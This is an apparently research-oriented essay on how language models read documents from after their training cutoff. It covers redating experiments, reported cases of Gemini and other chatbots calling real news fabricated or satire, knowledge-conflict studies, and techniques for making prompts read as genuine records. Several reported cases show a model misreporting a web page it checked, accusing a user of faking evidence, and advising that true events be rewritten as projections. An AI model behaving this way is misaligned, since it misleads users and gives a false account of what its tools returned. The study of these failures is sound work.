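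It is tempting to read this as the model disbelieving the future, but surprisal doesn't measure belief. The model's probability for a text combines all the readings it considers possible:

$$P(\text{text}) = P(G)\,P(\text{text} \mid G) + P(I)\,P(\text{text} \mid I)$$

A low total log-probability can come from doubt about whether the document is genuine or from ignorance of the period, and surprisal doesn't distinguish the two. Reading a document as fiction can even lower its surprisal, because some subjects, such as rockets in the 1920s, appear more often in novels than in news reports.

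The belief explanation is especially weak for the TypewriterLM test because the prompt gives the year after the description. The model has scored nearly all of the text before it reaches the date, so the high surprisal must come mostly from the content. The historical models' surprisal also begins to climb shortly before their cutoffs, when the date was still inside their training period.

The measurement becomes informative if the text stays the same and only the date in the header changes. The experimenter puts the header first and scores only the text after it, so any difference in surprisal is due to the date.

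### Later documents with known endings

Historical models make this comparison possible with documents that really do come from after the cutoff. Archives hold many newspapers from 1939, which are about as far from talkie's cutoff as the battery article is from the cutoffs of the newest models. The experimenter knows these newspapers are genuine and can compare the model's continuation with the real text. Nobody can do this yet with a current model and a newspaper from 2035.

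The experimenter gives the model the first half of a 1939 report under its true date, then measures the probability it assigns to several endings. One is the real second half. Others continue the report as a story, a forecast written in 1930, or a news item of the 1920s. The experimenter then repeats the test with the date changed to 1928.

Suppose the real ending is 40 bits more probable than the story ending when the report is dated 1928, and 35 bits more probable when it is dated 1939. The real ending is still far more probable under the later date, but mostly because it fits the first half of the report much better. Changing the date shifts the odds by 5 bits, a factor of 32, towards the story ending. If this shift were near zero across many reports, and the 1939 date made the real ending more probable than the 1928 date did, the model would be using the date as a genuine one.

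*Chronologic* already scores models in much the same way, using texts from 1831 to 1930. Each of its 866 questions has an answer from a period text and several wrong answers, some factually wrong and others from the wrong period. On questions that asked for missing text, the base version of talkie gave the right answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a version with the same architecture trained on modern web text. So the probabilities reflect how well a model knows a period. Testing for fiction readings this way would require texts from after 1930.

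Underwood and colleagues also found that models recognise a poor answer more easily than they write a good one. A model might therefore rank the real ending of a 1939 report above a fictional one, yet still write fiction when it continues the report freely. The experimenter should test both ranking and free writing, and have a reader who doesn't know the date in the header sort the free continuations into categories such as news, story and forecast.

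Talkie learned from error-filled machine transcriptions of printed pages, so a clean modern transcription of a 1939 newspaper would look unlike anything from its period. Running the test documents through the same kind of transcription software would remove this difference. The experimenter should use Talkie's base version, because Levine and colleagues trained the chat version with the help of two modern Claude models and acknowledge that this affects its behaviour. Talkie is also a better choice than TypewriterLM for testing newspapers, since its data includes newspapers, patents and scientific journals, while almost 98% of TypewriterLM's data comes from one collection of library books.

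Some text from after the cutoffs has also passed the filters. Talkie can name Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM when Czechoslovakia was founded, and it answered 1918, five years after its cutoff. They traced this to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882, whose later volumes had passed the filter under the date of the first one. In their formal test, which required the right year and a correct detail, the historical models recalled at most 0.1% of events after their cutoffs. But the best version of TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of events before its cutoff, so the test would miss much of the later information in the models.

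Leaked documents can reveal later facts to a model, and even a few could also teach it that its collection continues past the cutoff. A 1918 volume in a collection that supposedly ends in 1913 is one such document. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a model which has never seen later data would predict it. Talkie has seen some, so if it continued a 1939 report as news, that would not refute them. The test is cleanest for years well beyond any in the leaked text.

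## How chat models handle real news from after their training data

Pasting a news story published after a chat model's training data ends into that model is a rough version of the 1939 newspaper test. The story is genuine, but the model sometimes calls it invented. Most of the published cases involve Google's Gemini models, and most come from users who posted a conversation because it was strange, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

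The reports mix cases where a model is wrong about the date, judges a document to be invented, or suspects that it is being tested. Only the second counts as a fiction reading, and any of the three can occur without the others. For example, a model that takes the year to be 2024 may treat a 2025 date as a typo and use the document normally. A model that has the right date may still call the document hypothetical.

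### Gemini 2.5 in the spring of 2025

On March 29, 2025, a Gemini 2.5 user started the thread *Time craziness from the past* (2025) on Google's developer forum. The model insisted that it was May 2024. When the user gave the real date, it wrote about a hypothetical future, and it also called a screenshot of the user's phone showing the date hypothetical. It called Donald Trump's presidency speculative. The user had a plug-in for reading web pages, and the model claimed that a site showing the current time had confirmed the 2024 date. A live clock would not have shown a 2024 date, so the model either failed to read the page or misreported it.

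A few days later, another user was debugging a script and described the exchange in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). In its visible reasoning, the model noted that the dates in the script's output were far in the future and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user said it was April 3, 2025, the model listed possible explanations, with a typing error as the most likely and a test of its awareness as another. It then replied that it was April 3, 2024. The model had the wrong date, but it treated the output as real with a bad timestamp, not as fiction, and continued analyzing the script.

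Another user in that thread fared worse while troubleshooting a fault in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and computers on a network. The model kept blaming a wrong date in their environment, so they went looking for a cause that didn't exist.

*Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (2025) gives the clearest example from that spring of a model reading a real document as fiction. A user had given Gemini 2.5 a long document to review. The model correctly gave the current date as April 3, 2025, but described the Southern California fires of January 2025 and sources published in March as being in the future. It asked whether the document was a scenario analysis and advised rewriting completed events as projections. Following this advice would have made an accurate report false. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a similar mismatch between a model's stated year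 and its verb tenses.

### Gemini 3, from November 2025 to February 2026

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before Google released it. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) and BusinessGhana reported his X posts about it. The model denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and pointed to details in the images that supposedly gave them away. He then realised he had left the model's search tool off. Once he switched it on, the model found the same headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

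The model rejected the facts when the user supplied them but accepted the same facts from a tool. This fits the earlier point about independent sources, since a user can't easily forge what a search tool returns. But this was a single conversation, and Karpathy didn't set out to compare the two conditions.

A LessWrong post from the same month described Gemini 3 editing a newsletter about real events as though it were fiction. An editor who mistakes a news report for a story might tighten the plot and leave factual errors uncorrected.

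Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who used several AI models at work, reported a milder version. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 12, 2026), he describes asking Gemini 3.0 Pro ordinary questions and reading the summaries of its reasoning.

| Question | How the reasoning explained the search results | Test mentioned in the parts Kaufman quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | Satire or an alternate reality | No |
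| Which language models are at the frontier? | Speculation about future models | No |
| The vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* | Simulated results for a counterfactual scenario | Yes |
| The most surprising events of 2026 so far | A fictional setting, a request for predictions or a wrong system clock | Yes |

Kaufman says the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it spent a lot of time and computation working out what kind of hypothetical it was in. It correctly named Pete Hegseth in response to the first question. For the question about the vice president, it planned to answer as if the search results were current reality, which is how Hubinger and colleagues had thought a predictor might treat a recognised prompt.

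That strategy works when the search results contain the fact the user wants, but it is riskier when the user wants the model to add something. For the question about surprising events, the model planned to write a forecast framed as current news. A reader would have no way to tell which "events" had happened.

*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes another 2026 case, in which a user was converting a website with Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The model offered to add references for some claims about a war, and every link it added was dead. It then wrote that it had thought 2026 was in the future. Models also invent links for other reasons, so the wrong date may not have caused this. Google's ordinary Gemini web app gave the same user several good, current links.

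### Denials with no document to judge

Other developers' chatbots made a related mistake when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. That morning *Wired* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why it had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes *Wired* as saying it used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT answered that it had not happened. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Gemini got it right.

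Perplexity also denied the capture, and suggested that such claims came from misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) criticises this wording for implying that the user had been misled. When CJR's Tow Center put the question to ChatGPT on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. That version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024 and is unlikely to have been retrained in two days, so CJR attributes the change to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Results still varied between testers. In an article updated the same day, Republic World (2026) reported that ChatGPT had called the reports speculative while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed them.

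These denials are weak evidence of how a model reads a document, because the chatbots that got it wrong apparently had no news report in front of them, only a user's claim that nothing in their training data supported. Gemini's record is more informative. The model got the news right in January, but in February Kaufman found that it had called real search results satire in its reasoning. A survey that counted only wrong answers would therefore miss many cases where a model reads real documents as fiction.

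### How often models call real news fabricated

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a study of AI forecasting, Zhang and Stadie (2026) collected real market news from four two-week periods, the last ending on July 31, 2026. They first checked that the models knew nothing of these periods. Without search, every model answered "unknown" to questions about 20 dated events of 2026.

They then assembled 195 sets of five news passages, with one passage in each set invented by another AI model. They showed four models one passage at a time, along with the current date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

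| Model | Invented articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged | How many times more often it flagged invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1 |

Claude Sonnet 5 flagged more than two thirds of the real news, so the problem isn't confined to Gemini or to models from 2025. Zhang and Stadie argue that a model can't check an event from after its cutoff, so real and invented news look alike to it.

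The flags are nearly useless in everyday use. Suppose again that 99 of every 100 recent documents are genuine. Out of 10,000 documents, the models would flag about 98 of the 100 invented ones and about 4,520 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 2% of the flagged documents would be invented.

When told that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one in 94% of the sets, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that they can rank passages by how suspicious they are but put the line between real and fabricated in the wrong place. In the terms used earlier, they weigh the clues reasonably well but start from the wrong odds. The fabricated article came first in the forecasting runs, so its position may have helped if the researchers kept that order here.

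The study has no comparison with genuine news from before the cutoff, so some of the 45.7% may have nothing to do with dates. Asking about fabrication invites suspicion, and the passages were fragments of about 220 words. Running the same passages under several dates, as in the redating test, would separate these effects from the effect of the date.

Whether the models doubted a document also depended heavily on the task. A model that rejects real news when asked whether it is authentic can still rely on invented news in a task that doesn't raise the question. Zhang and Stadie put an invented article among the sources that three of the models used to forecast stock returns. In a simple setup with one search and one forecast, the models relied on the invented event in 95% of their written reasons and expressed doubt about it in 6%. Across five such setups, the article reversed 82% of the forecasts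 that had pointed the other way.

These models date from around the middle of 2026, and neither this study nor the user reports cover the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5. More recent cutoffs should help a little because less of the news will be surprising to the model, though some always will be. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives January 2025 as the cutoff for the Gemini 3 series, so Karpathy was talking to a model that was ten months behind. Claude Opus 5.5, with a stated cutoff of June 2026, is about four months behind in October.

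### Proposed causes

**Heavy reinforcement learning** might teach a model that surprising situations are usually constructed. In this training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, and developers often build the tasks artificially, with made-up files, users and dates. Two of Kaufman's four traces mention a test, which fits this explanation, and in other settings researchers have seen Gemini models describe artificial environments as puzzles or simulations. But this evidence bears mostly on why models suspect they are being tested. Ordinary web text already gives a model reason to judge a document invented, so reinforcement learning isn't needed to explain that judgment. A developer could test whether it contributes by giving the same recent articles to versions of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning.

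**Training against planted instructions.** Attackers hide commands for AI models in web pages and documents, and developers train models to resist them. A reader of Kaufman's post guessed, without data, that this training may also make models distrust unusual content. Zhang and Stadie's forecasting results count somewhat against this, since models that generally distrusted retrieved text would be unlikely to base 95% of their forecasts on invented articles. However, those articles contained no instructions, and the study didn't include Gemini 3.

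**A stated date that looks like part of a scenario.** The direct evidence for this comes from only one trace. In Gemini's reasoning on Kaufman's question about the vice president, the prompt's stated date of February 12, 2026 appears as support for the idea that the results were simulated. The inference has some basis, because people who write role-play prompts and test questions state dates too. A stated date therefore does little to distinguish a real conversation from an invented one. The trace is also only the model's account of its reasoning, and it may not show what determined the judgement.

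Fine-tuning on example answers, usually the first step in turning a base model into a chat model, probably makes a wrong date harder to correct. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two small models, OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, for the current year at different stages of training. Before this step, the average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016, and the models gave their chosen year a probability of only 4 to 6%. Afterwards, both answered 2023 to every version of the question, with an average probability of more than 50%. The most common year in the fine-tuning data was also 2023, so the models learned a confident answer from data that would soon be out of date. This better explains why a model argues about the date than why it calls an article satire.

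### What helps

Live search has the best record of correcting models about recent news. It ended Karpathy's argument and corrected ChatGPT's answer about Maduro. It may also explain why the Gemini web app gave the right date in April 2025 while the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, was a year behind. One participant in the Gemini 2.5 thread pointed out that models in AI Studio have no tools unless the user enables them, and Google's guide shows that developers have to add search to a request.

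A model can still misjudge the facts it finds through search. Kaufman's Gemini called its search results satire. In the forum thread *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a developer complained that Gemini 2.5 Flash, even with search, described the 2025 Super Bowl as yet to happen.

The usual advice on the forum is to state the date in the system prompt, with mixed results. In *Time craziness from the past*, one participant reported that Gemini 2.5 ignored a system prompt giving the date as April 15, 2025. Another found that the model gave the right date on April 17 and used it to count the days left in an experiment. Neither posted enough detail to explain the difference. Even when a stated date works, it mainly corrects the model's idea of today's date, and the model that mistook a real report for a scenario analysis already had the date right.

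Developers can also tell the model its training cutoff, so that it has a reason to expect events it doesn't know about. None of the user reports compares answers with and without this statement. An unofficial page called *Gemini 3 Pro* reproduces what it presents as that model's system prompt, though the text's authenticity is unconfirmed. The text tells the model to follow the date it has been given when writing search queries, and to remember that it is 2025. That reminder became wrong on January 1, 2026, and it applies to writing search queries, not to interpreting the results.

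Zhang and Stadie's 94% result suggests another possible remedy, telling the model in advance how likely a document is to be genuine. A system prompt might state that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025, that it is now February 2026, and that nearly all the documents it will see are genuine and describe events that aren't in its training data. This is untested, and it would make the model easier to fool with an invented article. That risk may be acceptable to someone who only wants help editing a newsletter, but it probably shouldn't be to a company that lets a model act on incoming news.

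### How far this applies to base models

All of these cases involve chat models, and several of the behaviours depend on that. A base model has no user to accuse of trickery. It has also had no reinforcement learning in artificial tasks and, if the OLMo2 results are typical, has no firm answer to what year it is. Much of Gemini 3's behaviour when it argued with Karpathy about the date probably came from training that a base model never had.

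The reviewed report from April 2025 is more relevant. Gemini 2.5 had the right date and still treated January's events as future ones. This suggests the model has an implicit sense of the present that the stated date didn't change. Base models have such a sense too, and van Adrichem and colleagues found that it persists through later training. A base model given the same report might therefore continue it as a forecast. Or it might do better than the chat model, because it hasn't been asked to assess the document.

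Most researchers can use Gemini 2.5 and the models in Zhang and Stadie's study only in their chat versions. The OLMo2 models are available in both base and chat versions, so an experimenter could give both the same post-cutoff articles and compare how often each continues them as news. If the chat version treated more of the articles as fiction, the difference would come from the training that turned the base model into a chat model.

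## How models handle accounts that contradict what they know

A counterfactual document contradicts what a model has learned, whereas a news report from after the cutoff usually only adds to it. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues proposed testing this harder case by changing the number of spatial dimensions to seven in an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook and seeing how a model continues it. They chose physics because researchers can work out what the correct altered continuation would be.

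### A textbook with seven dimensions

The altered excerpt might look like this:

> Space has seven dimensions. A point charge at rest produces an electric field that points straight away from it, with equal strength at equal distances. One metre from the charge in our example, the field is 640 newtons per coulomb. Two metres from it, the field is

Hubinger and colleagues expected a model to write science fiction, the original textbook with the change ignored, or correct physics in seven dimensions, but they allowed for other outcomes. Another possible outcome is a real text about extra dimensions, which physicists do write. The continuations below are illustrations, not model outputs.

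| Reading | How the excerpt might go on |
|---|---|
| Correct physics in seven dimensions | "10 newtons per coulomb, because the field weakens with the sixth power of distance." |
| Original textbook, with "seven" taken for an error | "160 newtons per coulomb, because the field weakens with the square of distance." |
| Real text about extra dimensions | "160 newtons per coulomb. Four of the dimensions curl up so tightly that they make no difference at this scale." |
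| Science fiction | "anyone's guess. The captain's instruments came from a flatter universe, and no two of them agreed." |

Both numbers follow from *Gauss's law*. The total field passing through a sphere around a charge stays the same however large the sphere is, so the field at any distance is that total divided by the sphere's surface area. A sphere of radius *r* has a surface of 4π*r*² in three dimensions and 16π³*r*⁶/15 in seven. With *q* for the charge and ε₀ for a constant, the fields are:

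$$E_3 = \frac{q}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 r^2} \qquad\qquad E_7 = \frac{15\,q}{16\pi^3\varepsilon_0 r^6}$$

Doubling the distance divides the field by 2² = 4 in three dimensions and by 2⁶ = 64 in seven. *Regularization, Renormalization, and Dimensional Analysis* (2008) gives the general rule that the field in *D* dimensions weakens as 1/*r*^(*D*−1).

A model could get the exponent right by copying a pattern, so the experimenter should check other details too. A formula that has *r*⁶ but keeps the 4π gives a field 2.6 times too strong, which suggests that the model changed the exponent without redoing the derivation. The experimenter can also check the number of magnetic field components. According to *Generalizing Cross Products and Maxwell's Equations to Universal Extra Dimensions*, the magnetic field has *N*(*N*−3)/2 more components than the electric field in *N* dimensions. Both fields have 3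 components in three dimensions, but in seven the electric field has 7 and the magnetic field has 21.

Even a perfect continuation wouldn't show that the model read the excerpt as genuine, because a model could get the physics right while treating the excerpt as a mathematical exercise. In the world the excerpt describes, gravity would also weaken with the sixth power of distance, so planets would have no stable orbits and there would be nobody to write textbooks. The experiment tests whether a model can reason from a premise that contradicts its training, which it must do to continue any counterfactual document well.

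Nobody appears to have published this exact experiment. The closest test gives models observations from an altered world instead of a page to continue. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes a world where force is proportional to speed (*F* = *mv*) instead of acceleration (*F* = *ma*). In one of the 12 observations, a block moves at full speed the instant someone starts to pull it. In each of five trials, a model had to work out the rules and then predict new cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found the rules every time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell back on *F* = *ma* in four of its five trials, even though the observations in its prompt contradicted it.

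In a harder world, every measurable quantity lost 1% of its value each second, and all 15 trials failed. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size using ordinary physics. In the textbook excerpt, the equivalent mistake would be writing that the field weakens unusually fast and then giving 160, so the experimenter has to score the number as well as the wording. Asking the model to check its own work is unlikely to help, because its reviews reported no error in at least two thirds of the trials that contained one.

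*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) had eleven frontier models run experiments in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws, including gravity that follows a fractional power. The strongest model passed only half. But those models had to discover each law from experiments, while the seven-dimensional law follows from a standard textbook rule in electromagnetism.

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a scale for altered physics that could be used to sort the continuations. An answer scores 3 if it applies the new law correctly, 2 if it tries but makes a significant error, 1 if it mostly falls back on real physics, and 0 if it refuses or is irrelevant. The experimenter would need to add a category for continuations written as science fiction.

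### Impossible, unlikely and meaningless events

A model that answers 160 may have missed that the excerpt describes an impossible world, or it may have detected this and corrected it. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked inside eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters for signs that they distinguish possible events from impossible ones. They used four kinds of sentences, describing for example a drink chilled with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (*inconceivable*, meaning that the sentence makes no sense in any world).

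As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers paired sentences from different categories, such as improbable and impossible events, recorded the activations at each final full stop, and averaged the differences between the paired sentences. This average gives a direction in the model's activations that separates the two categories. The researchers tested these directions on sentences from other studies. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted the sentences at least as well as the model's own probability for each sentence, and sometimes far better.

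The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The first column of figures gives the share of people who called an event possible. The other two columns estimate that share, one from the directions and one from sentence probability.

| Event | People who called it possible | Estimate from the directions | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
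| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Going five days without sleep | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Going five years without sleep | 5% | 25% | 60% |

A model assigns nearly the same probability to a sentence about cleaning a cloud as to one about cleaning a road. Its internal directions separate the two clearly, so the model can hold information about what is possible that its sentence probabilities don't show. A model that receives a record of impossible events therefore has a strong clue that the record isn't genuine, even if the sentences sound ordinary.

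The distinction between improbable and impossible events was the last to emerge, both during training and as models grew larger. It also matters most for a counterfactual document. A weak model may treat an improbable event, such as a battery lasting 30,000 cycles, much like an impossible one, such as a laboratory in seven-dimensional space. A prompt about an impossible event still has a right continuation, because one can work out what would follow if the laws of physics were different. Nothing follows from an inconceivable event, such as a charge that weighs yesterday, so a prompt about one can't test anything.

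These results come from single sentences with no surrounding text. The researchers have only preliminary evidence that the directions affect what a model writes.

### Stories and role-play

Surrounding text can greatly change these internal signals. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in models' internal representations that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The first direction they found reversed when a prompt declared it "opposite day", so it was tracking the answer the prompt called for rather than the true one. They then refitted the direction to give the same result with and without that prompt.

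They then gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The script presented the AI's lines as Gemma's own, though Gemma had written none of them. Afterwards the model still separated true from false on basic science, and its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. On questions about chakras, false answers now scored as true, and its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero.

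Stories had much less effect. In one test, the user asked for science fiction and the model replied with a story about a civilisation inside the sun. The direction barely changed, even for questions about the story's subject. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name had more effect, though still far less than the conversations.

When a story is clearly labelled, the model can continue it without changing what it represents as true. That fits the fiction reading of the battery article, in which the model invents an electrolyte without drawing on its knowledge of chemistry. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test a document that claims to be a record, but their method could be used to do so. An experimenter could present the same text as a novel and as a report, ask questions about its contents, and compare how far the direction moves. A larger shift after the report would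 suggest that the model treats it differently from a story.

Finding no shift would be harder to interpret, because models can play a part convincingly without one. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They tested it on claims the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. With only a system prompt, the model identified as the character every time, but how true it represented those claims to be hardly changed.

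Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers did little more. It raised the scores of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. When the researchers had the model assert such a belief and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims of the period that are still true. When it backed down, it usually stayed in character.

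The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true. They used different models and measurements, but the prompts may explain more of the difference in results. Gemma was given a conversation with arguments for the claims over several turns, in what looked like the model's own words, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly told the model who it was. If that is the reason, a long document containing arguments for its premise should affect a model more than a header naming its author. Nobody has tested both kinds of prompt on one model with one measure.

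When a model continues a document, it may not matter whether it represents the premise as true, as long as it reasons from it. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested this reasoning by asking questions whose answers depended on the false belief. The fine-tuned model's answers were consistent with the belief only 34.5% of the time. If that rate carried over to the textbook excerpt, the model might state that space has seven dimensions and then use the inverse-square law in the next exercise.

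Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that models may play historical characters easily because they have already learned those roles. The training data has no record of a battery researcher in 2035, so that role may be harder for a model to play.

### When a document overrides a learned fact

Studies of *knowledge conflicts* examine what a model does when a document contradicts something it learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London, followed by a question about it.

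Early results conflicted. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in real passages and found that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages written around the false claim, and the models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to coherence. When only a name is swapped, the other details in the passage still fit the original name, and a model can detect the mismatch.

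Jeripity Venkata's experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it used single sentences, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. It does show that acceptance depends heavily on the task. When five chat models saw the sentence followed by a question, most accepted it almost every time, with rates of 99.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.4% for GPT-5.5. When the models answered first and then saw the contradicting sentence, those rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. In this second setup, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects but 53.8% for famous ones.

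Instructions had the largest effect. The models almost always followed the document when instructed to use only the document, and did so between 6% and 71% of the time when instructed to use their own knowledge. Giving a model a record to continue is closest to the plain setup, since it doesn't ask for the model's own view. Questions such as "What is the field really?" would move the model towards its own knowledge and spoil the test.

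Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the effect of coherence on 31 models, many of them base models. They began with one-line false facts, such as "The capital of Poland is London", then replaced each line with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same claim. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points (range 1 to 57).

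Length alone doesn't explain this. Unrelated text about plant cells, placed between the false fact and the question, had a similar effect on the larger Pythia models but often the opposite effect on newer models. Adding more true statements about other countries' capitals pushed the Pythia models back towards the learned answer. The unaltered parts of a real document may do the same, because they repeatedly cue what the model learned in training.

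It is hard to predict whether a particular model will follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training. Larger models generally relied more on what they had learned. Qwen3 chat models were more likely than their base models to follow the document, while Ministral's standard chat models were less likely. Rephrasing the question could change how often a model gave its learned answer by up to 95 percentage points, so a result obtained with only one wording may be due to that wording.

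Models can also hedge between a document's answer and the one they learned in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes keeping both answers, with an explicit prior for how far to trust the document. This prior plays the same role as the starting odds that a document is genuine. Hedging is useful in an answer to a user, but a real textbook that teaches that space has seven dimensions wouldn't add that most physicists count three. A model that adds this remark to a continuation is commenting on the document instead of predicting its text.

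Models also accept invented material more readily when it is coherent, even if it contradicts nothing they know. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 chat models write exam questions about concepts that don't exist and then answer one another's questions. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the questions that a model had written directly and 87% of those that a model had based on an invented paragraph, although Opus never saw the paragraph. Models could often tell that a concept was fictional when asked, yet they answered questions about it anyway.

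The answers also matched the invented answer key 54% of the time for the first kind of question and 86% for the second, compared with 25% for guessing. This weakens Jermyn's plan to sample several textbooks and compare them, since models can agree on things none of them could know.

The findings on coherence suggest running the seven-dimensions experiment with two versions of the excerpt. The first would change only the word "three" to "seven" and keep the surrounding inverse-square formulas. That change would look like a typo, so the model should usually return to the original text. The second would also change every formula and worked number to match, which a typo couldn't explain. Because these changes reveal part of the answer, the scored continuation should depend on something the excerpt hasn't shown, such as the number of components in the magnetic field.

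## How to write a prompt that reads as a genuine record

Rewriting every formula in the seven-dimensional textbook makes them consistent, so the change doesn't look like a typing error. Someone who wants a model to continue the 2035 battery article as a real record can make other changes. The easiest takes a few words, while the hardest would need real people to sign a document.

### A name at the top of the page

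Putting a trusted name on a document narrows down who could have written it. Hubinger and colleagues saw this when they gave the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to text-davinci-003, set to always choose the most probable next word. Given only the title, the model sidestepped the task, called the problem complex, and recommended defining an AI system's goals and then building a framework with ethical considerations. The researchers think a paper with that title would probably contain something like this if somebody wrote it today.

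When the title began with "ARC Technical Report", the model at least seemed to make a real attempt. It wrote an introduction explaining that AI systems often pursue a single goal, such as profit, and then announced a full solution.

A confident author with no solution would write the same introduction, so the output need not be the model's best attempt. Text-davinci-003 also had training beyond plain text prediction, which makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers tried some of these prompts on the base model davinci, and it too seemed to predict that a document with the first title wouldn't contain a solution.

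The prompt is weak partly because of where it stops. Introductions to genuine reports preview the findings, so a model can continue one faithfully without solving anything. It helps to end the prompt where a genuine author would have to state the answer next. The battery abstract stops after "The gain comes from", which an author could complete with "new materials". In a methods section, an author who has written "The electrolyte was" has to name a compound.

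An expert's name in a prompt is also only a claim. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn starts from a prompt in which a simulated researcher, Alice, introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher, but an overconfident person would say the same. Jermyn therefore adds Alice's proofs of 132 mathematical theorems, which an incompetent Alice couldn't have written. These proofs can't show that she is much better than the best living mathematicians, because the user can only supply proofs that people have already found. To show that, the prompt would report that she has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers confirmed her solutions.

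The user doesn't have those 47 solutions, and Alice could have manipulated the checkers. So Jermyn would first ask her for some of the proofs and check them outside the simulation. Similarly, if the article goes on to give a measurable property of the named compound, such as the voltage at which it breaks down, a battery engineer can look that up.

### Page layout, repeated sightings and outside reports

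A web page collected for training often includes more than the article, such as an address, a byline, a section name or, in an archived copy, the date the archive captured it. Someone writing a story about 2035 seldom adds these details, so they are slight evidence that a document is genuine.

There is little direct evidence that a realistic page layout makes a prompt read as a genuine record. The closest finding, by Fouilhé and colleagues, is that models accept a false claim more readily inside a fluent passage than on a line by itself, which concerns content more than layout. Layout is also very easy to copy, and copying it can introduce mistakes. For example, a page template from 2026 may include a 2026 copyright line, which would be wrong on an article from 2035.

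Hubinger and colleagues also suggest showing the model the same post on several different days, none of them April 1. An April Fools' post normally goes up on the day itself, so a copy from mid-March is strong evidence against a prank. A copy from November with two corrections adds a little more. The dates don't help rule out fiction or a forecast, because novels and forecasts stay online just as long. Nobody appears to have tested this framing.

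In a plain text prompt, three copies of one page in a row need some explanation, since few real documents look like that. Correction histories and archive capture lists do record the same page repeatedly, so either format would work better than a sentence saying that the article appeared on three dates. The writer should also avoid denying outright that the article is a prank, because people mostly write "This is not an April Fools' joke" around April 1.

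Reports by other people are evidence against several readings at once. A novelist rarely supplies a news story, a grid operator's tender and an irritable letter from a competing laboratory, all about the same battery. In the earlier calculation, most of the benefit depended on whether the model treated the second document as independent of the first. The source of a report may also matter. When Karpathy argued with Gemini 3, the model accepted the headlines only when its search tool returned them.

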